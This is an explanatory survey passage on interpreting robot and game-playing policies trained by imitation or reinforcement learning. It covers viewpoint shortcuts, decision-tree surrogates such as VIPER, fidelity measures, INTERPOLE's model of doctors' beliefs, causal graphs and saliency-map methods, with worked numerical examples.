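H is entropy, the uncertainty about a factor, measured in bits. A factor with two equally likely values has 1 bit of entropy, and one with eight has 3. I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result runs from 0, when the factors are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other.

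Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that within each one every task is equally likely to appear from any of its viewpoints. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, which is 1 bit, and nothing more about the task. So I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of u is the average of its entropies within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which of them the recording belongs to, and the same goes for v. If C is the sum of the four within-dataset entropies, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and

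Ī(u, v) = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

With one task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. With two equally likely tasks and two viewpoints in each, C is 4 bits and Ī is 0.5. With eight of each, C is 12 bits and Ī is 0.25. More variety therefore weakens the link between viewpoint and task, as measured by Ī, but the viewpoint still provides 1 bit of information about the task in all three cases.

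Sharing tasks or viewpoints between the sub-datasets can reduce that bit itself. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on Ī that falls to zero when the two overlap completely, but their proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two cameras. The first uses task 1 in 90% of its demonstrations and, independently, camera 1 in 90%, while the second uses task 2 and camera 2 at the same rates, also independently. The overlap is complete, so the stated limit is zero, but Ī is 0.32. Someone collecting data would have to balance the combinations as well as include them all.

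### When a robot obeys the camera

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO tasks in which the robot has to put a bowl on a plate. They built pairs of sub-datasets, each combining certain bowl positions and instructions with a certain range of camera angles, and then tested three policies with the combinations swapped. The policies were a diffusion policy that received no instructions, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. People watched the recordings and scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if the behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it followed the instruction.

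Widening the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made all three policies rely less on the shortcut. Each went from no successes on the swapped combinations to at least some. The shortcut faded before the policies learned to do the task properly, so for a while they failed without relying on the camera. More bowl positions helped the two policies that received instructions but not the diffusion policy. Xing and colleagues chose camera settings around the point where the behaviour changed, so the results show what makes shortcuts stronger or weaker but not how common they are.

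More varied demonstrations could also lower performance. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, so each camera angle identified a single task. MiniVLA's success on the swapped combinations dropped to zero.

In the clearest case, Xing and colleagues further trained π0 on a real robot arm. They used 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag to a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When they showed the policy the left camera's view and told it to move the snack bag, it went for the tissue bag, following the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

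Researchers compared two repairs in a similar set-up. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, so that the two sub-datasets shared a task. The other used an image generator to show each recording from the other camera's position.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on swapped combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With third object | 0 | 75% |
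| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

The success with the third object is more surprising, because the new demonstrations never showed the original objects from the missing angles. They did show one task from both angles, which was apparently enough to stop the policy from using the camera angle to choose its task. The real-robot tests had only ten trials per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a shortcut score of zero is hard to attribute to chance.

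### What an explanation has to separate

An explanation of a cloned policy has to distinguish between features that coincide in the training data, and agreement with the recordings is a poor way to do this. Suppose someone fits a decision tree to the policy that brakes for the dashboard light. A tree that tests for the pedestrian instead would choose the same action as the policy in 398 of the 400 frames, a fidelity of 99.5%, but would give the wrong reason for almost all of those actions.

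Telling the two apart requires observations in which they disagree, such as a lit dashboard on an empty road. How the policy behaves in these cases is more informative than whether it fails. Chen and colleagues' robot failed when the extra cubes disappeared, which could mean either that it had relied on them or that the scene was unfamiliar. Xing and colleagues' robot carried out the task for the other instruction, as would be expected if the policy chose its task from the camera images instead of the instruction.

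Experiments like these work when someone already suspects a particular feature. Xing and colleagues knew to swap the cameras because they had paired each camera with a task themselves. They acknowledge they couldn't identify the specific shortcuts policies learn from a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, and call for interpretability methods that could find them.

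## Readable models that copy or replace the neural network

A person can read every condition in a white-box model, such as a small decision tree. That could help with the problem Xing and colleagues had, because a reader might notice a test on the camera angle without having suspected one. Some researchers train a neural network and then fit a surrogate, a white-box model that copies the network's choices. Others train a readable policy from the start, without a neural network. In reinforcement learning, Saulières counts 34 works that fit surrogates and 54 that train readable policies directly. Half of the 34 surrogates are decision trees.

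*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) shows how compact such a model can be. In one of its test problems, a tiger chases a randomly moving antelope around a five-by-five grid. The two animals can be arranged in 625 ways, and a tree of eight rules covers them all. For example, when the antelope is against the left wall and the tiger is far to the right, the tiger closes the horizontal gap. Xiong and colleagues computed this tree from the game's rules and rewards, which is a different procedure from fitting a tree to an existing network.

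### Fitting a tree to a network

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test compares one feature of the state with a threshold, for example by checking whether the gripper is less than five centimetres above the can. Each series of answers ends at a leaf, which holds an action. CART, the usual fitting algorithm, starts with all the examples in one group and tries every feature and threshold. It keeps the split that makes the actions on each side most alike, then splits each side in the same way until the tree reaches a size limit.

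The readable model learns from examples that the network produces. An engineer who runs the network, records its states and actions, and fits a tree to the recording is doing behaviour cloning with the network as demonstrator, so the errors compound as before.

Most researchers therefore adapt DAgger, with the network as the expert. CART fits a first tree to a recording of the network. That tree controls the agent, the network labels each state the tree reaches, and CART fits a new tree to all the data so far. After several rounds, the researchers keep the tree that performs best. DAgger is much easier to use here than with a human expert, because a network can label any number of states.

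### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of states in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the network. A high figure can be misleading for a task with many steps. Suppose a tree agrees with the network 98% of the time, and disagreements at different steps are independent. The chance of no disagreement over 100 steps is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. Over the 400 steps of a 20-second robot task, it is 0.03%. For an even chance of matching the network throughout 100 steps, the tree would need a fidelity of 99.3%.

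In practice, disagreements between the copy and the network are rarely independent. If they all occur when the gripper is near the edge of the bin, many runs will contain none and a few will contain a lot. A single fidelity figure doesn't show this uneven spread, even though the situations where the copy fails are often the ones a reader wants explained.

The figure also depends on how common each action is and which states the experimenter uses. If a driving policy holds its speed in 95% of frames, a tree with a single leaf marked "hold speed" has a fidelity of 95% and explains nothing. A tree may also agree with the network in the states the network reaches, but not in the states the tree reaches when it is in control.

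### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove that fidelity and performance can be almost completely unrelated. Their example is a corridor where the agent starts in the middle. With one choice of numbers, the agent has 30 steps, a door near the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end holds a reward of 29.5. The best policy walks left and goes through the door.

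One very simple copy of that policy always walks left. It makes ten moves and agrees with the best policy on nine of them, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. Another very simple copy, which always walks right, agrees with the best policy on only one of its ten moves but earns 29.5.

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. It needs two quantities from the network's training. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the network from then on, and V(s) is the return to expect from following the network throughout. The weight of a state is

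w(s) = V(s) − min over a: Q(s, a)

which is the amount the agent would lose by taking the worst available action.

For example, when the ball in the game Pong is about to pass the paddle, the right move wins the point (V = 1) and the worst move loses it (Q = −1), so the weight is 2. When the ball is at the far side of the court, a wrong move is easy to correct, and the weight might be 0.05. VIPER follows the DAgger procedure but draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the first state appears 40 times as often as the second. CART then uses most of its splits on states where a wrong move matters.

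The resulting trees are much smaller. The table shows how many nodes (tests and leaves together) each method needed to reach a given score in Pong, where 21 is perfect.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because a small tree trained to copy a complex network may use up its few tests on situations that hardly affect the return. They prefer to optimise the tree for return directly. This approach is better suited to building a controller than to explaining a network, since what the network does in unimportant situations is also part of its behaviour. VIPER's weighting involves a similar compromise, because a tree that is accurate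 in the states where mistakes reduce the return most may disagree with the network in many others.

VIPER is also harder to use on cloned policies, because behaviour cloning provides no estimates of return. Bastani and colleagues mostly used networks trained by reinforcement learning, which does provide them. For networks without a Q-function, they substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. In a cloned network, that probability mainly reflects how consistently the demonstrator chose the action, so the weights would probably favour the states where the demonstrator was most predictable. Those aren't necessarily the states where mistakes have the worst consequences.

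### Choosing the features as well as the tree

A tree is only as readable as the features it tests. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) used the fitting procedure to select those features from a large set. They worked in a traffic simulator where cars follow a track with junctions and each car's action is one of five levels of acceleration.

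They began with eight simple operations, such as finding a car's position, finding the next junction ahead and subtracting one speed from another. Nesting these operations up to six levels deep produced 308 candidate features. One is the difference between a car's speed and that of the car in front. Every feature has a plain meaning because a person can trace the operations that produced it.

The fitting algorithm is a version of CART that treats some disagreements as worse than others. The impurity of a node *n*, which the splits try to reduce, is

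I(n) = Σₐ Σₐ′ Pₙ(a) · Pₙ(a′) · |a − a′|

where Pₙ(a) is the share of examples at the node with action *a*. If the five levels are numbered 1 to 5, a node split evenly between levels 1 and 2 has an impurity of 0.5, and one split evenly between levels 1 and 5 has an impurity of 2. The algorithm first grows a tree until every leaf contains a single action. It then prunes the tree step by step, which yields a series of ever smaller trees, and the user picks one that balances accuracy against size.

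Bewley and colleagues used decision trees to copy two handwritten controllers, although Zheng and colleagues describe the target of this work as a trained agent. The first controller was a decision tree with 39 leaves and six features. The second took more nearby cars into account and adjusted speed continuously, so no finite tree could match it exactly. From 125,000 recorded examples, even the smallest trees they evaluated predicted more than 90% of the actions of both controllers. The best score for the second levelled off at about 97.5%. When moderately pruned trees drove the cars, there were one or two collisions or traffic jams in 100 runs for copies of the first controller and three or four for copies of the second.

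The trees' performance depended heavily on the choice of features. Bewley and colleagues also tried a plausible set that described nearby cars by distance, angle, speed and heading but left out the junctions. Trees limited to this set were less accurate and could not drive acceptably. Trees trained only on the smallest track did badly on other tracks, probably because the smallest track produced too few different arrangements of cars.

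High accuracy doesn't prove that a tree found the features the controller used, because many of the 308 candidate features are related. Bewley and colleagues scored the trees on accuracy and driving, not on whether they recovered the six original features. Their method also works from recordings, without running the controller on new situations. This makes it suitable for human demonstrators, who can't answer thousands of queries, but it gives up the main advantage of copying a network, which can answer them.

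### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested copying on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained simpler models to imitate networks that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, a process called distillation. This produced about 40,000 policies: 35,000 for classic control problems such as balancing a pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

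The copies were of four classes: linear policies, which compute a weighted sum of the state's values; ordinary decision trees, which test one value at a time; oblique decision trees, which test weighted sums of several values; and very small neural networks, with two layers of at most 16 units each.

On the classic control problems, the copies almost always matched the expert, and the small networks did best. On the simulated robots and Atari games, the copies fell short of the expert on average. Trees tended to do best on the Atari games, although 400 policies is a small sample. Copies trained by DAgger clearly outperformed those trained by behaviour cloning, which is consistent with the argument about compounding errors.

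Success depended heavily on how many numbers describe the state. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 numbers, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. Even Pong was easier than it would be from pixels, because Kohler and colleagues used a version of the games that supplies object positions instead.

In Pong, simpler policies did better than more complex ones, and in a lunar landing task, policies could become considerably simpler before their scores fell. Kohler and colleagues suggest that a limit on complexity may prevent a policy from fitting accidental details. The class of policy that best balanced readability and score varied by task. It was a small network for the lunar lander and a tree for Pong.

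To compare readability without recruiting people, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every calculation spelled out. They measured the time the program took to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees choose actions faster than small networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but they can take up more bytes. These proxies for human understanding don't account for whether the features mean anything to the reader.

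None of these three studies copied a network trained on human demonstrations. Their results show that surrogates can work when the state is a short list of meaningful numbers and the expert is consistent. People are less consistent than programs, so a network trained on their demonstrations may be harder to describe with a few rules.

### A readable model of a doctor's decisions

Hüyük and colleagues fitted their model, INTERPOLE, directly to doctors' decisions, so it doesn't need a neural network to copy. The decisions come from the records of 1,737 patients who had check-ups every six months. At each visit, the doctor decided whether to order an MRI scan and saw a three-level dementia rating. If there was a scan, the doctor also saw whether the hippocampus, a brain region, was below average, average or above average in size.

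The model assumes that the doctor is weighing three possibilities: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. The belief b(s) is the probability the doctor gives to condition *s*, and it changes after each visit by the rule

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Σₛ bₜ(s) · T(s′ | s, aₜ) · O(zₜ | aₜ, s′)

Here *a* is the doctor's action and *z* is what the doctor then observes. T is the probability the doctor assigns to the patient moving from one condition to another, and O is the probability the doctor assigns to observing *z* in a patient with condition s′. The sign ∝ means the values are rescaled to add up to 1.

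The second part of the model turns beliefs into actions. If μₐ is the point that belongs to action *a* in the space of beliefs, the probability of choosing that action is

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²)

A large η makes the doctor nearly always choose the action whose point is closest to the current belief, and η = 0 makes the choice random. Beliefs that are equally far from two points form the decision boundary between the corresponding actions.

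In a simplified example with two conditions, healthy and impaired, the doctor thinks impairment is 50% likely and orders a scan. The doctor expects a small hippocampus in 60% of impaired patients and 20% of healthy ones, and doesn't expect the condition to change between visits. If the scan shows a small hippocampus, the doctor multiplies the initial probability of each condition by the chance of that result, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for impaired and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for healthy. Dividing 0.3 by the total of 0.4 raises the probability of impairment to 75%.

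In this example, the point for "order a scan" is at 60% impaired and the point for "no scan" is at 10%, with η = 2. The chance that the doctor orders a scan rises from 65% at the old belief to 83% at the new one. The boundary lies halfway between the points, at 35%. This number is the explanation a reader takes away, because this doctor usually orders a scan when their suspicion is above it.

The records never contain the doctor's beliefs or the patient's true condition, so the fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the current estimates of T, O, the starting belief, η and the points μₐ to calculate how probable each sequence of hidden conditions is. It then adjusts the estimates to make the recorded actions and test results more probable, and stops when it can't improve them further.

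INTERPOLE fits T and O to the doctor's actions as well as to the test results, so they describe the world as the doctor sees it. Hüyük and colleagues tested this on a simulated doctor who wrongly believed that a diagnostic test rarely misses the disease. The doctor declared a patient healthy at about 90% confidence, usually after two negative results. INTERPOLE recovered the 90% threshold. A rival method, which first estimated the test's true accuracy, reproduced much the same behaviour but estimated the threshold at about 70%. Two models can therefore predict a demonstrator's actions about equally well but explain them differently.

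INTERPOLE had an advantage in the simulation, where patients' conditions and test results followed the same kind of model that it assumes. In the real records, the doctors' beliefs are unknown, so Hüyük and colleagues could only check how well INTERPOLE predicted the doctors' actions. One measure was the chance that a model ranks a visit with a scan above a visit without one, where guessing would score 0.5. INTERPOLE scored 0.60 and a neural network trained by behaviour cloning scored 0.61. The readable model was almost as accurate as the network, but neither predicted the doctors' actions well.

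That weakens the conclusions about individual patients. Hüyük and colleagues report that 6.5% of patients were apparently diagnosed late, meaning that a delayed scan was followed by near-certainty that the patient was deteriorating, and that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary because no result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much. An auditor can use such findings to choose which cases to examine, but a doctor may have had reasons that the three conditions and twelve possible observations leave out.

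Nine clinicians from four countries reviewed the model. All nine preferred its account of changing beliefs to a plain list of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to an explanation based on rewards. This is evidence that experts find the account plausible. Hüyük and colleagues say that the model describes how a doctor effectively behaves, but they do not claim that it identifies the doctor's real intentions.

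### Automata and subtasks

A robot's task often has stages, which finite automata like those in Leech's 2019 thesis represent as named states. An automaton for the can task might have the states "approach", "grasp", "carry" and "release", and move from "grasp" to "carry" once the fingers have closed. A reader can check it for missing transitions. If no arrow leads from "carry" back to "approach", a robot that drops the can will continue to the bin with an empty gripper.

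According to Zheng and colleagues, Leech's automata are compact, and people can read their states as logical statements. Saulières describes two works in which researchers convert existing networks with memory into Moore machines, which are automata with one fixed action for each state.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled a drink-pouring robot with a hierarchical policy, in which one part chooses the subtask and another carries it out. Zheng and colleagues report that this split let the researchers explain both the robot's decisions and the causes of its failures. If a pour goes wrong, it helps to know whether the robot chose the wrong subtask or performed the right one badly.

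Both projects trained their policies on demonstrations already labeled with the correct subtask. The subtask names are therefore reliable, but people chose them in advance, so a policy limited to the states "grasp" and "carry" cannot reveal a stage that nobody labeled.

### Skills without labels

Ex-PERACT, the robot agent that Zheng and colleagues compared with others, finds its skills without such labels. It cuts each demonstration wherever the arm almost stops or the gripper opens or closes. A network then turns the camera images and the instruction into a list of numbers. Vector quantization replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed table, and the entry's number is the skill code. A second network uses the code, the instruction and a three-dimensional model of the scene to choose the next movement.

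An automatic motion planner produced the demonstrations, ten for each of eight tasks. When the wording of the instructions varied, Ex-PERACT succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on average, compared with 43% for PERACT, the same agent without skill codes. Each task had only 25 attempts, so the results for individual tasks are rough.

Zheng and colleagues interpreted each code by collecting the instructions that occurred with it and displaying the most common words in larger type. Code 4 occurred with instructions to open drawers, take meat off a grill and slide blocks, which suggested "grabbing an object". Code 10 occurred with instructions to stack blocks and screw in bulbs, which suggested "placing an object on top of another". Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these interpretations are human guesswork.

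The basic weakness of the word clouds is that an instruction describes a whole task, while a skill is only part of one. The word "drawer" would appear in the clouds for both reaching for the drawer and pulling it open. It is also unclear how much the codes influence the robot, because the second network still receives the scene and the instruction and could choose many movements from those alone. Changing only the code would be a better test of what it does.

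### Graphs of what the policy uses

In *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) train a network called CAIL that produces a graph along with each decision. For their hospital data, the graph connects patients' symptoms to the drugs a doctor might give. An arrow from a symptom to a drug means the network uses the symptom in its decision about the drug.

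Because the reasons for a treatment can change as an illness progresses, CAIL learns several template graphs, three in these experiments. At each step it uses the patient's history to combine the templates into a weighted mixture, with most of the weight usually on one. The network then passes information about the variables along the arrows of the mixed graph and predicts the action from the result.

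Training penalises unnecessary arrows and also rules out loops. If G is the table of arrow strengths for *d* variables, the condition for having no loops is

tr(exp(G ∘ G)) − d = 0

where G ∘ G squares each entry. The exponential adds up paths of every length through the graph, and the trace, tr, picks out those that return to their starting point. With no such paths, the trace is exactly *d*.

Zhao and colleagues tested the graphs on simulated oscillators, whose true connections they knew. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, CAIL's graphs scored 0.95 with five oscillators and 0.91 with fifty. The best alternative method scored 0.82 and 0.63. When the connections changed over time, CAIL's scores fell to 0.82 and 0.72. Using a graph barely reduced prediction accuracy. On records of patients with sepsis, CAIL predicted 98.17% of treatment decisions correctly, and the same network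 without a graph predicted 98.18%.

CAIL uses Granger causality, in which one variable counts as a cause of another if it helps to predict it. A dashboard brake light would therefore count as a cause of braking. Zhao and colleagues say that the graph shows what the network uses, not what causes what in the world, so an arrow from the light to the brake would correctly explain a confused policy. But the oscillator test measures whether the graph matches the real connections, so a graph that correctly showed a network's reliance on a misleading variable would score lower.

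The design also lets information affect the predicted action in two ways that the graph doesn't show. First, the part of the network that predicts an action always receives the previous action directly, whatever the arrows show, and de Haan and colleagues' experiments showed how easily a policy can come to rely on the previous action. Second, the mixture of templates depends on the patient's whole history, so a symptom with no arrow to a drug could still affect the decision by changing which template the network uses.

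### Where readable models fail

Bastani and colleagues found a surrogate that misrepresented its network. They simplified Pong so that the player only had to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes copied the network and matched its perfect score. They then used a program that checks logical formulas to search all the permitted starting positions for one from which the tree would lose. The search found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The network did not make this mistake, so someone who read the tree as an explanation would have wrongly concluded that the network had this flaw.

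The tree can instead replace the network as the policy, so that it no longer matters how well the tree represents the network. Bastani and colleagues repaired their tree by adding one test at the top, then used the checker to confirm in under five seconds that it could never lose. Comparable checks on a network are much harder. For the Atari version of Pong, they calculated how far a state could change before the policy's action changed. This took less than three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

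Replacing the network only works if a tree can perform the task, and demanding tasks need large trees. A three-node tree, which applies a single test, can balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below its network (4,014 against 4,189). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not interpretable in practice because people can't work through the calculations themselves.

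A tree that is too large to understand as a whole can still be useful for explaining single actions. If the 769-node Pong tree were perfectly balanced, each decision would involve only eight or nine tests, which a person could follow.

Camera images are harder to handle, because another component must first turn the pixels into named features. In Pong, Bastani and colleagues' network played from images, but their tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Some researchers extract a list of objects from each image and fit the tree to that list. The extractor is often a neural network too, so part of the computation remains unexplained.

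The list of features also limits which reasons can appear in the tree. If the list includes pedestrians but not the dashboard, a tree that copies the policy that relies on the brake light has to test for pedestrians instead. Bewley and colleagues' trees did badly without junctions because no other feature on the list could replace them. When the list includes a good substitute, accuracy does not drop, so it does not reveal that a feature is missing.

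Adding the missing feature isn't enough. If the light and the pedestrian coincide in every example, splitting on either one divides the data equally well, so CART has no basis for choosing between them. Collecting more data of the same kind or growing a larger tree doesn't help.

The best way to address this is to query the network on altered states. An experimenter can switch on the light while the road is empty, record what the network does, and add the result to the tree's training data. The altered states also need their own fidelity score. If 100 of them are added to 10,000 ordinary examples, a tree that fails to match the network on all 100 can still have an overall fidelity of 99%.

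Testing the network on altered states also has limits. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, so an experimenter with Bewley and colleagues' 308 candidate features would have to choose which ones to vary. Some combinations could never occur on a road, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it drives. When the input is an image, changing one feature means editing the picture convincingly without introducing another change that the network responds to instead.

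A readable policy trained directly on demonstrations can't resolve the coincidence either, because the demonstrator is usually no longer available to respond to an altered scene. It may learn to brake for the light, as a network would. But its rule is visible, so someone who can drive can see the mistake and remove the light from the features before the car goes on the road.

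## Heatmaps of the pixels a policy responds to

A saliency map scores each pixel or patch of one camera image by its effect on a trained policy's output. Researchers usually draw the scores as colours over the image, which makes a heatmap. Unlike a decision tree, a saliency map doesn't require someone to list the features to test. For the driving policy that brakes whenever its dashboard light is on, the map should have a bright spot on the dashboard, even if nobody had thought to check there.

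Saulières sorts these maps by whether their scores come from gradients, changes to the image, or a network's attention weights. Fifteen of the 32 works on saliency maps in that survey use attention.

### Gradients

Calculus can give the rate at which a neural network's output changes with each of its inputs. If f(x) is a number that the policy outputs, such as a steering angle, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the pixel's score is

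Sᵢ = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Gradient maps take little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the scores for all the pixels. But they describe only the effect of very small changes. If the policy is already certain to brake, dimming the dashboard light slightly may not change the output, even though switching the light off would.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) add that the pixel changes a gradient picks out often have no physical meaning, because no real scene would produce them. They found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret and developed an alternative.

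### Blurring one patch at a time

Their method blurs a small area of the image and measures how much the policy's output changes. The altered image is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + blur(I) ⊙ M

where M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen location and fades out over the surrounding pixels. The score of the location is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π stands for the raw scores the network gives the possible actions before converting them to probabilities. If blurring the ball in Pong changes the scores of two actions from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.4, 1.8), the location gets a value of ½ × (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered images for a screen of 80 by 80 pixels. They chose blurring because a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might respond to.

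In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to copy an expert program's choices in three Atari games. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most probable action, but gave control networks random values there. All the networks scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In the saliency maps, however, the hint pixels were bright only for the networks that could use them. When 31 students watched one network of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% judged the control network's strategy more robust. That share rose to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

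These heatmaps are harder to interpret when the policy has memory. As the ball approached in Pong, the heatmap for a strong agent trained by reinforcement learning highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. But they blurred only the current frame, so the agent might also have been using the ball's path from earlier frames. In a rough test of memory, they reduced the agent's stored values by 1%, which had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle.

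### Random masks

Changing one patch at a time can miss a region whose information is also available elsewhere in the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once. Their method, which they developed for image classifiers, draws a coarse grid of seven by seven cells and keeps or hides each cell at random. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and runs the network on what remains visible. After N masks, the score of pixel λ is

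S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where f is the network's output for the decision in question and E[M] is the average value of a pixel's mask. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the smoothing, this is simply the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

Suppose an image has only three parts (a pedestrian, a lit dashboard light and a tree) and the policy brakes mainly for the light. There are eight possible masks, all equally likely.

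| Visible parts | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Tree | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 |
| Pedestrian and tree | 0.3 |
| Light | 0.9 |
| Light and tree | 0.9 |
| Light and pedestrian | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.9 |

The average braking probability is 0.9 in the four rows where the light is visible. It is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.6 in the four with the pedestrian and (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.55 in the four with the tree. The tree has no effect on the policy, and its score equals the average of the whole table, so a reader should compare RISE scores with that average and not with zero. The pedestrian's score is slightly above the average because the policy responds to the pedestrian when the light is hidden. Blurring the pedestrian alone would not have revealed this response, since the policy still brakes with a probability of 0.9 as long as the light is visible.

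Real images need far more masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps were still noisy. At 8,000 runs per image, explaining each of the 400 images in a 20-second robot task would take 3.2 million runs of the network.

### Attention weights

Many recent robot policies are transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each one as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a token collects information from other tokens in proportion to its attention weights. For a token that the network will turn into an action, the weight on patch *i* is

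αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where the network computes the list *q* from the action token and the list kᵢ from the patch, and *d* is the length of both lists. The weights add up to 1 over all the tokens the action token can draw on. The heatmap is just these weights drawn over the patches, so it needs almost no extra computation.

A large weight means that a patch contributed a lot to the mixture at that point, but later layers may not use that contribution. The patch's token may also contain more than the patch shows, because vision transformers are known to store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own (*GRAF-VLA*, 2026). A patch of bare table may therefore be bright for reasons unrelated to the table. A transformer also has many layers, each with several sets of weights called heads, so whoever makes the heatmap has to choose which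 weights to show.

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) combined attention with masking. They trained networks to predict steering from about 16 hours of human driving. Each network divided the image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and multiplied the features of each cell by an attention weight, which didn't make the predictions less accurate. Kim and Canny then blacked out each highlighted region in turn and discarded those that didn't affect the prediction, which were 62% of the regions in one dataset and 58% in another. They think so many regions had no effect because attention has to pick up anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, before the rest of the network determines whether it does.

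Adding attention doesn't guarantee a readable map. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added a standard attention mechanism to ChauffeurNet, a network that drives a car, and judged the resulting maps too vague to help interpret the network.

### Choosing the number to explain

Gradients, blurring and random masks all need a number to represent the policy's decision, and the choice of number can change the map completely. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the expected result of every move. A measure that adds up all these changes, like that of Greydanus and colleagues, therefore highlights White's queen.

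Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, first converts the expected returns Q into relative ones:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

where â is the chosen move. If removing the queen lowers every Q by the same amount, P stays the same and the queen gets no score. Otherwise, the fall in P when a piece is removed, Δp, measures how much that piece supports the chosen move. SARFA also calculates K, which is 1 if the removal leaves the other moves' relative values unchanged and falls towards 0 as they change more. The final score is 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is high only if both numbers are.

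Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps and 57% with no map. Maps of the wrong quantity were worse than no map, as players solved 41% with Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25% with a method that tracks only Q(s, â). Behaviour cloning provides no Q-values, but if a cloned policy picks from a fixed set of actions, its action probabilities could probably replace P.

A robot arm's action consists of several numbers at once, like the seven in the simulated can task, rather than one choice from a list. An experimenter can explain the finger command alone, but the map will then leave out pixels that affect only the arm's approach to the object. Measuring the distance between the old and new actions covers all the numbers, but the experimenter must then decide how many degrees of turning count as much as a centimetre of movement.

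*STAR* (2026) reduces the action to a single number by keeping its direction fixed, then takes the gradient of that number. Suppose the policy moves the gripper 3 cm to the right and 4 cm forward. The number is then in effect

0.6 × (movement to the right) + 0.8 × (movement forward)

which equals 5 for the chosen action. If a small change to one patch adds 0.4 cm to the right and takes away 0.3 cm forward, the number changes by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. The patch gets no score, although the gripper ends up half a centimetre from where it would have been. A distance measure would have counted the change.

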